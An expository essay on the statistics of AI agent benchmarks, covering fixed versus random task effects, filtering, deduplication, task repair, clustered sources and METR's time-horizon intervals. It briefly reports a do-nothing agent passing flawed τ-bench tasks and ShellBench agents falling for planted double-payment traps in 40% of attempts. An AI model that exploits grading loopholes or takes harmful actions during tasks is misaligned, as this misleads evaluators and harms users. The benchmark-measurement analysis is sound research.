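Psychologists have argued for decades over a problem with the same structure. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and an experimenter finds that they recognize the nouns faster. If the analysis averages each person's times for the nouns and for the verbs, it shows whether other people would probably respond the same way to these 40 words. It doesn't show that people recognize nouns faster in general, because the list may happen to contain unusually short nouns. Testing 400 people instead of 40 would not solve this, just as running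 an agent more often on the same tasks doesn't show how it would do on other tasks.

In mixed-model terms, the usual analyses treated words as a fixed effect when their conclusions required a random one. Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herb Clark made it well known in 1973 with a paper on what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* extends it to faces, voices, pictures and logic problems.

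A common response was to run two tests, one treating people as the sample and the other treating words as the sample. Each produces a number called F, which compares the difference between nouns and verbs with the relevant noise. Passing both tests is not enough for a claim about new people and new words, because each test ignores one source of noise. Clark's stricter test combines them:

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂).

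With F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 6, both results exceed the usual threshold of about 4, but min F′ is 48/14 = 3.4 and does not. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real difference to find. In extreme cases, the separate tests reported a difference at least ten times as often as they should have. Min F′ became very conservative when words varied little in difficulty or when people differed little in how they responded to the treatment, so it would miss many real differences in those cases.

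Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, replied that careful experimenters often need no separate analysis of words, because they have already controlled for differences between the words. They can match the lists for word length and frequency, or they can counterbalance them. In a counterbalanced comparison of two reading conditions, half of the participants see list 1 in the first condition and list 2 in the second, and the other half see the reverse. Every word then appears in both conditions, so a list of easy words cannot favour either one.

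Running two agents on the same tasks has the same effect, but the tasks can still differ in how much they favour one agent. This is why the standard error of B's lead over A was larger for the population than for the fixed suite. The two standard errors would be equal only if B had the same advantage on every task. Counterbalancing therefore justifies treating words as fixed if the effect is about the same for every word, which the experimenter should check.

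Tasks are fixed when a suite includes the whole population. A study of how quickly people recognize the names of the months can include all 12, which leaves no other months to generalize to. Likewise, a suite can contain all 100 reports that a firm wants an agent to produce every month. If the firm has 125 reports and tests a random 100, the case is in between, because the finite-population correction reduces the task variance to a fifth. According to *John W. Tukey's contributions to analysis of variance* (Speed, 2002), Tukey pioneered this finite-population approach to such experiments. Whether tasks count as fixed or random depends on how much of the population the suite contains, so 100 reports that are fixed for a claim about those reports can be a sample for a claim about a larger set.

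The psychologist Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument from an experiment's words to its task, laboratory and instructions. Researchers usually state their conclusions as if none of these mattered. In his view, a statistical model that treats them all as fixed cannot support such broad conclusions. Critics reply that many experiments test a theory's prediction in a case where it should hold, rather than survey possible conditions. A failure then counts against the theory even if the experimenter chose the case by hand.

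The critics' point applies to some uses of benchmarks. If a developer claims that an agent never deletes files without permission, one hand-picked task on which it does so is enough to refute the claim, so no random sample is needed. But a buyer who reads a score of 50% as a forecast for other work is using the suite as a survey, so Yarkoni's objection applies in full.

### What the wider interval can still tell a reader

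Some statisticians would consider requiring a physical random draw too strict. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, defends a "statistical pragmatism" that emphasizes the assumptions connecting models with data. Many respectable analyses involve no sampling from a list. A defender of population intervals for hand-picked suites can similarly use a superpopulation without believing that a vast collection of unseen tasks exists. The superpopulation is a device for showing how much the score depends on which tasks the makers happened to include, and reporting only rerun noise hides that dependence.

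There is a way to give this defence an exact meaning without any population. Shuffle the 100 tasks and split them into two halves of 50. With five runs per task, the observed success rates have a variance of about 0.21. The formula for a random subset gives a variance of

(0.21/50) × (50/99) = 0.21/99

for the score on one half. If that half scores 4 points above the overall average, the other must score 4 points below it, so the difference between the halves is twice the distance of either from the average. Its standard deviation is 2 × √(0.21/99), or 9.2 points. Half of this is 4.6 points, the same as the standard error for the population. The two always match if the evaluator uses the ordinary sample variance and the number of tasks is even.

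The wider standard error therefore describes the listed tasks, and it is worth reporting even if nobody sampled them from a wider population. It shows how much the scores on two random halves of the suite tend to differ. A reader who sees 4.6 instead of 1.0 learns that the score depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

Comparing two halves of a suite can't show how an agent would do on kinds of tasks the suite lacks, because both halves come from the same list. The two halves of the earlier suite of medium-difficulty tasks would have agreed closely, even though its interval missed the population accuracy. The standard error also may not show how much suites would differ if the makers started again. They might differ less than the formula predicts if experts have to fill a quota for each type of task, and more if experts choose tasks that are currently fashionable.

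The interval is more useful for rejecting a claim about the population than for establishing one. The population interval for B's lead over A included zero, so the 100 tasks would not have settled which agent is better in general even if they had been a perfect random sample. Doubts about how the makers selected them are no reason for more confidence. The main exception is a suite built to quotas, for which the simple formula may overstate the chance error. If the interval had excluded zero, the conclusion would have depended entirely on whether the suite resembles a random sample. A careful report would label the interval as assuming a random sample and explain how the makers chose the tasks.

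### How benchmark makers choose tasks

Bean and colleagues measured how often benchmark makers sample at random. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model helped to reduce these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and coded the final 445 benchmarks. Many benchmarks combined several ways of choosing tasks:

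| Method of choosing tasks | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and pick from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep items that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random: define a range of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience: use data that were easy to obtain | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for convenience sampling. In its results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it exclusively and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In its recommendations, the total is 27.0%. By either figure, convenience sampling was more common than random sampling.

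Makers wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, took items from earlier benchmarks for 42.6% and generated them with language models for 31.2%. Some benchmarks again fall into more than one category. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Even a random sample may not come from the population that readers care about. One randomly sampled benchmark, on rewriting informal text as academic prose, drew from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. That sample supports a claim about the text in that source, but a claim about students' first drafts would need a further argument.

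Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just 7.0% chose their tasks exclusively by random sampling, so at least 9% of the benchmarks used such statistics on tasks that weren't chosen purely at random. Bean and colleagues don't report how many of these statistics were about new tasks rather than reruns or disagreement between human raters, so we can't tell how many depended on treating the tasks as a random sample from a larger population.

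The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a selection counts as "targeted" or "criterion" is partly a matter of opinion. The review covers papers published up to 2024, most of them not about agents, and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only a large coding error would change the main result that more than four in five of these benchmarks involved no random sampling of tasks.

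## What hand-picking, filtering and deduplication do to a suite

Some recent agent suites start from thousands or even millions of real user requests, but their makers discard nearly all of them before the suite is finished, so the final tasks may not resemble a random sample of those requests. What we can infer from the score about performance on the original requests depends on the rules the makers used to discard them.

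If the raw requests are a random sample, a rule applied to each request separately, such as dropping any with a missing file, leaves a random sample of the requests that pass. The usual population interval stays valid, but only for requests that would pass the rule. A rule that compares requests with each other, such as dropping one because the suite already has something similar, also makes the remaining tasks dependent, so the interval may have the wrong width.

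### Sources and checkable results

A benchmark score can support claims only about the population its tasks were drawn from. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from one AI startup with more than 100 employees, who used an agent system at work from March to May 2026. A request from a hospital or a law firm could not have entered the suite, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent all organizations.

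Filtering reduced the 5,291 recovered requests to 852, or 16%. One rule removed very short messages, including one that was just a question mark. Other rules removed requests with lost attachments or broken web links. Requests also had to make sense on their own, which excluded one so vague that the original agent had asked the employee what it meant.

These rules are reasonable, because nobody can fairly grade an agent on a task that needs a file that no longer exists. But they also remove vague messages, which are a real part of office work, so an agent gets no credit for being good at asking what such messages mean. Zhong and colleagues also rewrote the surviving requests. In one, an employee had told the agent to wait for three sets of documents before drafting a daily report, but the benchmark version supplies everything in one message.

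The harness DeepAgents, running the model GPT-5.5, averaged 0.766 out of 1 on the 852 tasks. Its average over all 5,291 requests could have been anywhere from 0.12, if it had earned nothing on the discarded ones, to 0.96, if it had earned full marks on them. This range overstates the uncertainty because some of the discarded messages were hardly tasks, but the interval calculated from the 852 tasks doesn't account for any uncertainty from the discarded requests.

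Most makers also require that a program or a judge model can check the result. *RealClawBench* (2026), which uses logs from the harness OpenClaw, keeps only sessions in which the user's intent is recoverable, the starting files can be rebuilt, the result can be verified and the content is safe to release. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) takes some of its scientific research tasks from older datasets. It keeps only questions that an agent could answer with the tools the suite provides, and it leaves out every task that needs a graphics processor from one benchmark on reproducing published research. An agent's score on the remaining tasks is weak evidence of how well it would do research that needs such hardware.

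A checkable scoring rule can also change what counts as success. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 100 everyday assistant tasks, most of which require the agent to meet every criterion on a list. One task asks for a restaurant that every dinner guest can reach, afford and eat at, and for the names of the files the choice is based on. Out of 531 attempts by various agents, 522 picked the right restaurant but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they had not named the right files. The success rate is therefore 29% under the benchmark's rule, but 98% for a user who cares only about the restaurant. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information and rescored the same runs across the whole suite, the harness Codex moved from fourth place to first.

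### Picking the interesting cases

User sessions often contain many requests, most of which would make dull tasks. *DuMateBench* (2026) samples sessions from an agent platform with millions of users and selects one request per session as the task, with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

Taking one request per session changes the population even if each request is chosen at random from its session. Suppose half of the sessions have one request and half have nine, and an agent solves 80% of the requests in short sessions and 40% of those in long ones. A suite with one request per session gives an accuracy of 60%. But nine-tenths of all requests come from long sessions, so the accuracy over all requests is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%.

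Using a model to pick good tasks adds a further bias, whose direction is hard to guess. The model may tend to pick clear requests, which are easier, or substantial ones, which are harder. The suite can still be a random sample of the requests that Claude Opus 4.8 would select from such sessions, though few buyers would have asked about that population. The interval is valid for that population if the sessions are a random sample and nobody later removes tasks by comparing them with each other.

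A subset checked by hand can also differ from its parent suite. Zhong and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on 120 human-audited tasks from the full set of 852. DeepAgents with the model Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.749 on the full set but only 0.62 to 0.64 on the audited subset. Even if task scores varied as much as possible, the average of 120 random tasks would have a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.11 to 0.13 is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the audited tasks are harder than the rest, or the scoring differed between the two experiments.

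### Filtering by difficulty

Benchmark makers often want difficult tasks, because a suite that every agent solves is of little use. *ARE-bench* (2026) turns researchers' sessions with agents into tasks and admits only those of medium or high difficulty. The simplest way to find difficult tasks is to run an agent on candidate tasks and keep the ones it fails.

Suppose an evaluator does this with the 100-task suite, running the agent once on each task. The 40 tasks that the agent always solves drop out, and the 40 that it never solves stay. About 10 of the 20 uncertain tasks also stay, because the agent happened to fail them. The agent's score on the 50 remaining tasks is 0% by definition. If the evaluator reruns the agent on them, it fails the same 40 tasks but solves about half of the other 10, so it scores about 5/50, or 10%, compared with 50% before any filtering.

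The 10% follows from a short formula. A task with success probability p survives the filter with probability 1 − p, and the agent then solves it with probability p. The expected score on a rerun is therefore approximately

average of p(1 − p)/average of (1 − p) = run variance/(1 − accuracy) = 0.05/0.50 = 0.10.

The correct fixed-suite accuracy for the 50 remaining tasks is 10%. The evaluator chose those tasks because the agent failed them, so the 0% from the original runs is not an estimate of anything. This can mislead a developer who collects last month's failures as a test set and tries a new version of the agent on them. An unchanged agent would also rise from 0% to 10%, so that rise is not evidence of progress. Stricter selection reduces the effect. If the evaluator keeps only tasks that the agent fails five times out of five, the expected score on a rerun is below 1%.

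Five new runs on each of the 50 tasks would give a population interval of about 4% to 16%. This interval applies to tasks that this agent fails on a single attempt, and it does not contain 50%, the agent's success rate on tasks in general.

Filtering on success has the opposite effect. If a maker can write an answer key only for requests that some agent has already completed, the suite leaves out much of what agents can't do. If the suite kept only the tasks that the running example's agent solved in one run, that agent would score about 90% on a rerun. *ARE-bench* guards against this filtering by requiring that a session's record be enough to check the result "whether or not the original agent succeeded".

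When one model does the filtering and another takes the test, the tested model's luck doesn't affect which tasks are kept. But the suite now consists of tasks that the filtering model tends to fail, so the score depends on how far the tested model shares its weaknesses. The tested model would still score about 50% on the filtered suite if the two models' failures were unrelated, but 10% if they were identical.

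This matters most for comparisons. Agent B from the earlier example solves 6 tasks that agent A never solves, fails 2 that A always solves, and has the same success probability as A on the other 92. The table gives the expected scores when either agent does the filtering:

| Tasks kept | Number of tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 50% | 54% |
| Those that A failed in one run | 50 | 10% | 22% |
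| Those that B failed in one run | 46 | 15% | 11% |

B's lead grows from 4 points to 12 if the suite keeps only the tasks A failed, because this removes every task on which A does better than B and keeps every task on which B does better. If the suite instead keeps only the tasks B failed, B trails A by 4 points.

Koc and colleagues had each *ShellBench* task automatically reviewed for difficulty and fairness using runs of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which were later among the 12 models they tested. The review would put these two models at a disadvantage if it removed tasks they found easy, and at an advantage if it removed tasks as unfair because the models failed them. The top three models scored 62.5%, 61.9% and 61.4%, with GPT-6.1 Sol third, so a small bias could change their order.

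### Removing duplicates

Suppose a log holds 1,000 requests. Of these, 700 are near-copies of 10 templates, such as turning a weekly sales file into a chart, and the other 300 are all different jobs. An agent solves all 700 near-copies and 120 of the other 300.

The agent solves 700 + 120 = 820 of the 1,000 requests, or 82%. If a maker removes the copies, 310 tasks remain, and the agent solves 10 + 120 = 130 of them, or 42%. The agent's results are the same in both cases, but the 82% is its success rate across requests and the 42% is its success rate across different kinds of job. A manager who wants to know how much of the workload the agent could take over needs the 82%, while a developer who wants to know how many kinds of job it still fails needs the 42%.

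Deduplication keeps every distinct job in the suite, but a request based on a template has on average a one in 70 chance of staying. The usual 95% interval for the deduplicated score is 36.4% to 47.4%, far below 82%.

The deduplicated score also depends on how similar two requests must be to count as copies. If a looser rule merged the 180 jobs that the agent fails into 60, the score would rise from 42% to 130/190, or 68%. No rule is neutral. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) grouped tasks by the order in which an agent has to use its tools, and found that the standard measure of distance between two sequences often grouped tasks that differed in important ways. They replaced it with a measure that counts swapping two similar tools as a smaller difference than swapping two unrelated ones.

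Removing copies also means that the tasks are no longer independent draws, because keeping one request excludes any others that resemble it. The tasks are therefore spread more evenly over the kinds of job than a true random sample would be.

In an extreme case, a maker sorts a large log into 100 groups of similar requests and takes one request at random from each. The agent solves every request in 40 of the groups, none in another 40 and half in the remaining 20, and it always gets the same result when it repeats a request. Every suite built this way contains 40 certain successes and 40 certain failures, so only the results on the other 20 tasks can vary between suites. The standard error is √(20 × 0.25)/100, or 2.2 points. The usual formula gives 5.0 points, and so an interval more than twice as wide, because it also allows for chance variation in the number of easy tasks.

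With a score of 50%, the usual interval is therefore 40% to 60%, although 45.6% to 54.4% would be wide enough. Both intervals are for the average over groups, in which a group of ten requests counts as much as a group of ten thousand. If the 40 easy groups contain 70% of all requests, the 40 hard ones 20% and the mixed ones 10%, the agent solves 75% of requests, which is outside both intervals.

The interval's excess width depends on how similar the agent's results are within each group. In the log of 1,000 requests, 300 of the 310 remaining tasks had no copies, so removing the copies would make very little difference to the true standard error. Removing copies can also correct an interval that is too narrow. The usual intervals were far too narrow in Qiu's experiment, which used ten versions of each of ten problem templates. Those versions add little information because someone chose to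 produce ten of each, whereas the 700 near-copies in the log show what users actually ask for.

Both kinds of deduplication occur in recent suites. *MyPCBench* (2026), which has 184 tasks based on requests from OpenClaw users, dropped any request that nearly duplicated one already kept. *ShellBench* is closer to the example with 100 groups. Koc and colleagues started with about 10.5 million requests from people who had agreed to share them, clustered these by similarity of meaning, and kept the 250 largest clusters. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each cluster, found 233 clusters coherent, and wrote one typical scenario for each of those. Developers then built realistic files and applications around the scenarios, and 100 tasks passed the reviews.

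Requests outside the largest clusters could not be represented, and within those clusters each kind of request got one scenario, however common it was. Readers cannot correct for this by weighting the tasks by how often people make such requests, because Koc and colleagues withhold the dataset and its summary statistics for privacy reasons. So although *ShellBench* is based on millions of real requests, an agent that scores 62.5% would not necessarily satisfy 62.5% of them.

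For some comparisons, Koc and colleagues compute 95% intervals by resampling the tasks. A resample can include one kind of request several times and omit another, which the clustering would normally prevent. The intervals may therefore be somewhat too wide for a new suite built from the same clusters, though probably by less than in the extreme example, because a new suite would not contain the same 100 of the 233 scenarios.

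### Deleting and repairing flawed tasks

Some tasks don't measure what they should. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used agent benchmarks for two kinds of flaw. A task lacks task validity if an agent can complete it without the relevant skill, or cannot complete it even with that skill. It lacks outcome validity if the scoring rule marks a failed attempt as a success or a successful attempt as a failure. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

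The airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes some tasks that are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent is supposed to refuse. An agent that did nothing passed these tasks and scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

Deleting tasks with faulty grading improves a suite, but it can bias scores if makers look for faults only among the tasks that agents fail. Suppose a suite has 80 sound tasks, 10 that reject every correct answer and 10 that accept any answer. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks scores (40 + 0 + 10)/100 = 50%, which matches its success rate on the sound tasks. If the makers examine only the failed tasks, they delete the 10 that reject correct answers but miss the 10 that accept any answer. The score rises to 50/90, or 56%, which is too high even though every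 deletion was justified. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking surprising results in both directions, such as easy tasks that agents always fail and hard tasks that they solve while failing easier ones.

Automatic checks for flaws can also filter tasks by difficulty. Keren and colleagues generate customer-service tasks by computer and discard any that a checking agent can't solve with partial hints. When they tried this check on older tasks whose quality was known, nearly everything it passed was sound, but it rejected 25% of the sound airline tasks and 17% of the sound retail tasks. The sound tasks it rejected were probably the harder ones. If so, the check makes a suite easier as well as removing flawed tasks.

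Even a perfect repair changes the list of tasks, and so changes the fixed-suite accuracy. FrontierMath, maintained by the research organization Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that models can run Python code to help solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest set, and removed 7, leaving 43 problems, of which 31 were unchanged. Two of the 43 are public, and published scores normally use only the private problems, so a published score is now normally based on 41.

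A model that solved 25 of the original 50 problems would have scored 50%, if we ignore for simplicity that two are public. If all 7 deleted problems were among its failures, its score rises to 25/43, or 58%, though it has solved no more problems. If the 12 corrected problems were also among its failures and it solves them all in their new form, its score rises to 37/43, or 86%. If it had instead been credited with all 7 deleted problems and nothing else changes, its score falls to 18/43, or 42%.

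The old and new percentages therefore can't go on the same trend line. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the revision "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". A higher score on the new list can come from the repairs, better models or both, and separating these effects requires running the same models on both lists.

Rerunning only some models after a correction can make scores less comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, an earlier correction in January 2026 changed the statement of one problem, and Epoch AI then reran only the models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. This saved money and probably changed little, since only two of the rerun models solved the corrected problem. But the weaker models kept their results on the faulty version, so for a while the leaderboard compared scores on two slightly different suites.

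### How much of real work the suites cover

Benchmark makers usually remove duplicates to cover more kinds of task. But a suite can cover every kind of task without reflecting how often each one occurs. In the deduplication example, the 1,000 requests and the 310 tasks cover the same kinds of task, yet the agent scores 82% on one list and 42% on the other.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how much of human work agent benchmarks cover. They compared 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, against O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They used O*NET to classify work by domain, with 23 job families such as management or law, and by skill, with 41 detailed skills such as getting information. Because many tasks within a benchmark are alike, they sampled tasks in small batches until more tasks added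 little coverage, which left 10,288. GPT-5 then assigned each task to all the domains and skills it involves. On a random check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domains (job families) and 85.4% of the skills. These percentages match 13 of the 23 domains and 35 of the 41 skills, so a single task seems to have been enough for a category to count as covered. A benchmark's coverage has little to do with how many tasks it contains. WebShop, with 12,251 online shopping tasks, covers 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval, with 220 tasks from many occupations, covers 47.8%.

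The tasks are distributed much less evenly than the coverage figures suggest. Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Benchmarks mostly test the skills of getting information and working with computers, and rarely test dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark makers favouring work that is easy to describe in an instruction and verify automatically.

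They also warn that a task can belong to a domain without being typical of it. Many tasks are simplified versions of real work, and 27% need only one skill. Employment is also only one way to define what is typical. People may want to delegate a different mix of tasks than they do themselves, and a company choosing a coding agent has no reason to care that benchmarks neglect legal work.

Keren and colleagues design for coverage. They argue that people who write tasks by hand start with a story and work out the necessary tool use afterwards, so they keep returning to the same few patterns. Their method, TASTE, starts with the tool use. It generates 2,000 different plausible sequences of tools, sorts them into as many clusters as the suite needs tasks, and takes the most central sequence from each cluster. A language model then writes a customer's story to fit each sequence. Finally, TASTE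 makes the tasks harder by having the customer give vague or wrong information and by adding misleading records to the database.

Keren and colleagues used this method to extend τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. By one measure, the share of distinct tool combinations was more than twice as high in the new tasks as in the old ones. Scores fell sharply, with Gemini-3-Flash dropping from 88% to 44% on the retail tasks when the simulated customer was kept the same. They conclude that high scores on the old benchmark often reflect saturation rather than a robust ability to solve tasks.

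The drop alone does not show that narrow coverage had inflated the old scores, because the new tasks were also harder by design. In a separate test on airline and retail tasks, the last step of making tasks harder cut success rates by 36% to 55%, which is as large as the fall for Gemini-3-Flash. Neither suite shows how often real customers need each combination of tools. TASTE sets the sequence lengths itself and gives each cluster one task. At a shop whose customers mostly want refunds, the success rate might well be closer to 88%.

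### The case for curation

Makers still have reason to repair raw logs, because a repaired suite at least measures something definite. A random sample of unrepaired requests would include requests with missing files, answers that nobody can check and tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so even a precise interval computed from it would be of little use.

Selecting tasks also helps to rank agents using fewer runs, as Ndzomga's subsets of medium-difficulty tasks did, provided the selection doesn't depend on which tasks one of the compared agents failed. But the size of the lead on the selected tasks is no longer meaningful. On the eight tasks where A and B really differ, B leads by 50 points, compared with 4 on the full suite.

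A random sample will usually miss rare and dangerous situations. If a situation arises in one request out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 requests has a 90% chance of missing it. A benchmark's maker can instead build such situations deliberately. Some *ShellBench* workspaces contain phishing emails, and in one task a careless agent will approve a payment twice. The agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 attempts at that task (40%).

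To estimate how many of its payments would go wrong this way, a firm needs to combine this figure with its own records of how often similar traps occur. If one payment in 1,000 involves such a trap and the agent falls for it 40% of the time, the firm should expect about four of these errors in every 10,000 payments. The firm cannot treat 40% as the error rate for all its payments, because the task's makers planted the trap.

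## Suites built from a few sources: SWE-bench and METR's time horizon

SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs, all from 12 repositories, the collections of code behind Python projects such as Django. The sample size is 500 for a claim about other bugs in those repositories, but 12 for a claim about bugs in other repositories, because an agent that does well on one Django bug is more likely to do well on the next. A buyer's own code is in another repository, so the buyer needs the second kind of claim.

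### The design effect for tasks from the same source

Suppose a suite takes m tasks from each of k sources, and an agent attempts each task once. Let B be the variance of the agent's average success rate from one source to another, and W the variance of its results within a source. The average result on one source's m tasks has a variance of B + W/m. The score averages k such sources, so its variance is

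(B + W/m)/k.

If all km tasks came from different sources, the variance would be (B + W)/(km). Sharing sources multiplies it by the same design effect as for repeated runs, here 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W) is the share of variance between sources.

Suppose the 100-task suite has ten tasks from each of ten repositories, and ρ is 0.04. With one run per task, the total variance is 0.25, so B is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.04 = 1.36, which raises the standard error from 5.0 to 5.8 points. Even with unlimited tasks from the same ten repositories, the standard error would still be √(0.01/10), or 3.2 points.

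If the claim is only about those ten repositories, each repository's average is a constant. Repeating the evaluation would draw new bugs from the same repositories in the same proportions, so B drops out and the variance is W/(km) = 0.24/100, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points. If an evaluator draws t repositories from a list of T and makes a claim about all T, the finite-population correction, 1 − t/T, multiplies B. The correction is zero when the sample includes the whole list.

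### What concentrating a sample does to the score

Qiu's experiment, which drew school mathematics problems from few or many templates, also shows how much the score varies. A small mathematics model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many versions of each template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so a second version of a problem added little information. With that much of the variance due to templates, going from five to ten versions per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

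Agents' results vary much less between repositories than between templates. Qiu collected the published results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified and drew subsets of 40 bugs. For the median agent, differences between repositories accounted for 3.4% of the variance. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points when the 40 bugs were drawn at random and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two repositories.

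Qiu then tested whether an evaluator could have predicted these increases, using variances estimated from 15 other mathematics questions and the results of ten other agents. The table compares each concentrated sample with a well-spread one (100 problems from 100 templates, or 40 bugs drawn at random from the 500). A ratio of 2 means that the score's standard deviation is twice as large for the concentrated sample. The last column shows how often Qiu's 95% intervals, computed by resampling whole templates or repositories, contained the target.

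| Sample | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio | Predicted without finite-population correction | Coverage of resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems, 50 templates | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 97% |
| 100 problems, 20 templates | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.99 | 93% |
| 100 problems, 10 templates | 3.52 | 3.49 | 2.77 | 85% |
| 40 bugs, 8 repositories | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 91% |
| 40 bugs, 4 repositories | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 82% |
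| 40 bugs, 2 repositories | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 53% |
| 40 bugs, 1 repository | 1.16 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 0% |

Leaving out the correction made the predictions 13% to 21% too low for the mathematics problems and 25% to 35% too high for the bugs. The well-spread mathematics sample included a large share of the available templates, such as 30 of the 40 at one difficulty level, so its score varied less than the textbook formula implies. For the bugs, each concentrated sample drew on eight of the only ten repositories with at least five bugs, so the correction reduces the between-repository variance to a fifth of its uncorrected value. The score on such a sample even has a slightly smaller standard deviation than the score on 40 random bugs, which may include too many from one project.

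Resampling fails because it can only reuse the sources in the sample. If all 40 bugs come from one repository, so does every resample. The score never changes, so the interval has no width and never contains the target. Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from earlier results and multiply the usual standard error by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates, this raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. On the concentrated samples, the widened intervals contained the target 93% to 98% of the time. On SWE-bench, the results of three earlier agents were nearly as useful for planning as those of ten. The remedy did not work for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. For that score, the intervals contained the target as little as 76% of the time.

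A high ρ does not prove that shared sources caused it. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, another mathematics test, by subject and difficulty, and the formula roughly predicted how much the score varied when the mix of groups changed between samples. Keeping the mix constant removed the extra variation. On SWE-bench, too, adjusting for bug difficulty lowers the median share of variance between repositories from 3.4% to 1.2%. A repository may therefore matter mainly because its bugs are easier or harder than average.

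Qiu was always estimating the score on the whole pool, such as all 500 bugs, so the formula included the finite-population correction. A claim about new repositories should leave it out, because these 12 are a negligible part of that population. If the 12 were equally large, with ρ at 0.034, the design effect for the full suite would be 1 + 40.7 × 0.034 = 2.4. At a score of 50%, the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.5 points. The true standard error is higher, because three repositories supply more than half of the bugs. The calculation also assumes that 12 established open-source projects are a random sample of repositories, but a company's private code may differ from all 12 by more than they differ from one another.

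### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of agents' progress that raises the same questions on a larger scale. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

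p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β].

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 would succeed at 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, or a fifth of its 50% horizon, a typical ratio for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

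Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks: 157 software tasks from the HCAST collection, 66 actions that take a person a few seconds, and five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. They form about 80 families of similar tasks, each with one to 20 tasks. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, including 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it relies on estimates. An agent usually attempts each task six to eight times.

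METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 if all tasks counted equally and 1 if all families did. This stops large families from dominating the result, but the weighted population is neither a population of tasks nor one of families. METR found in March 2026 that leaving out the weights changes time horizons by less than 10%.

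### What METR's resampling imitates

To compute an interval, METR draws families at random from the roughly 80 available, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the 95% interval.

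The procedure simulates collecting the same number of new families from wherever these came from and testing the same agent on them. METR's intervals are therefore population intervals, with the family as the sampled unit. When METR (2026) released version 1.1, it said the intervals show how likely one would be to get the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks.

The suite's 80 or so families give resampling far more to draw on than Qiu's smallest samples do. But a resample can't include a kind of family that the suite lacks. Resampling also doesn't vary the human times, the shape of the curve, the agent's harness or METR's way of finding tasks.

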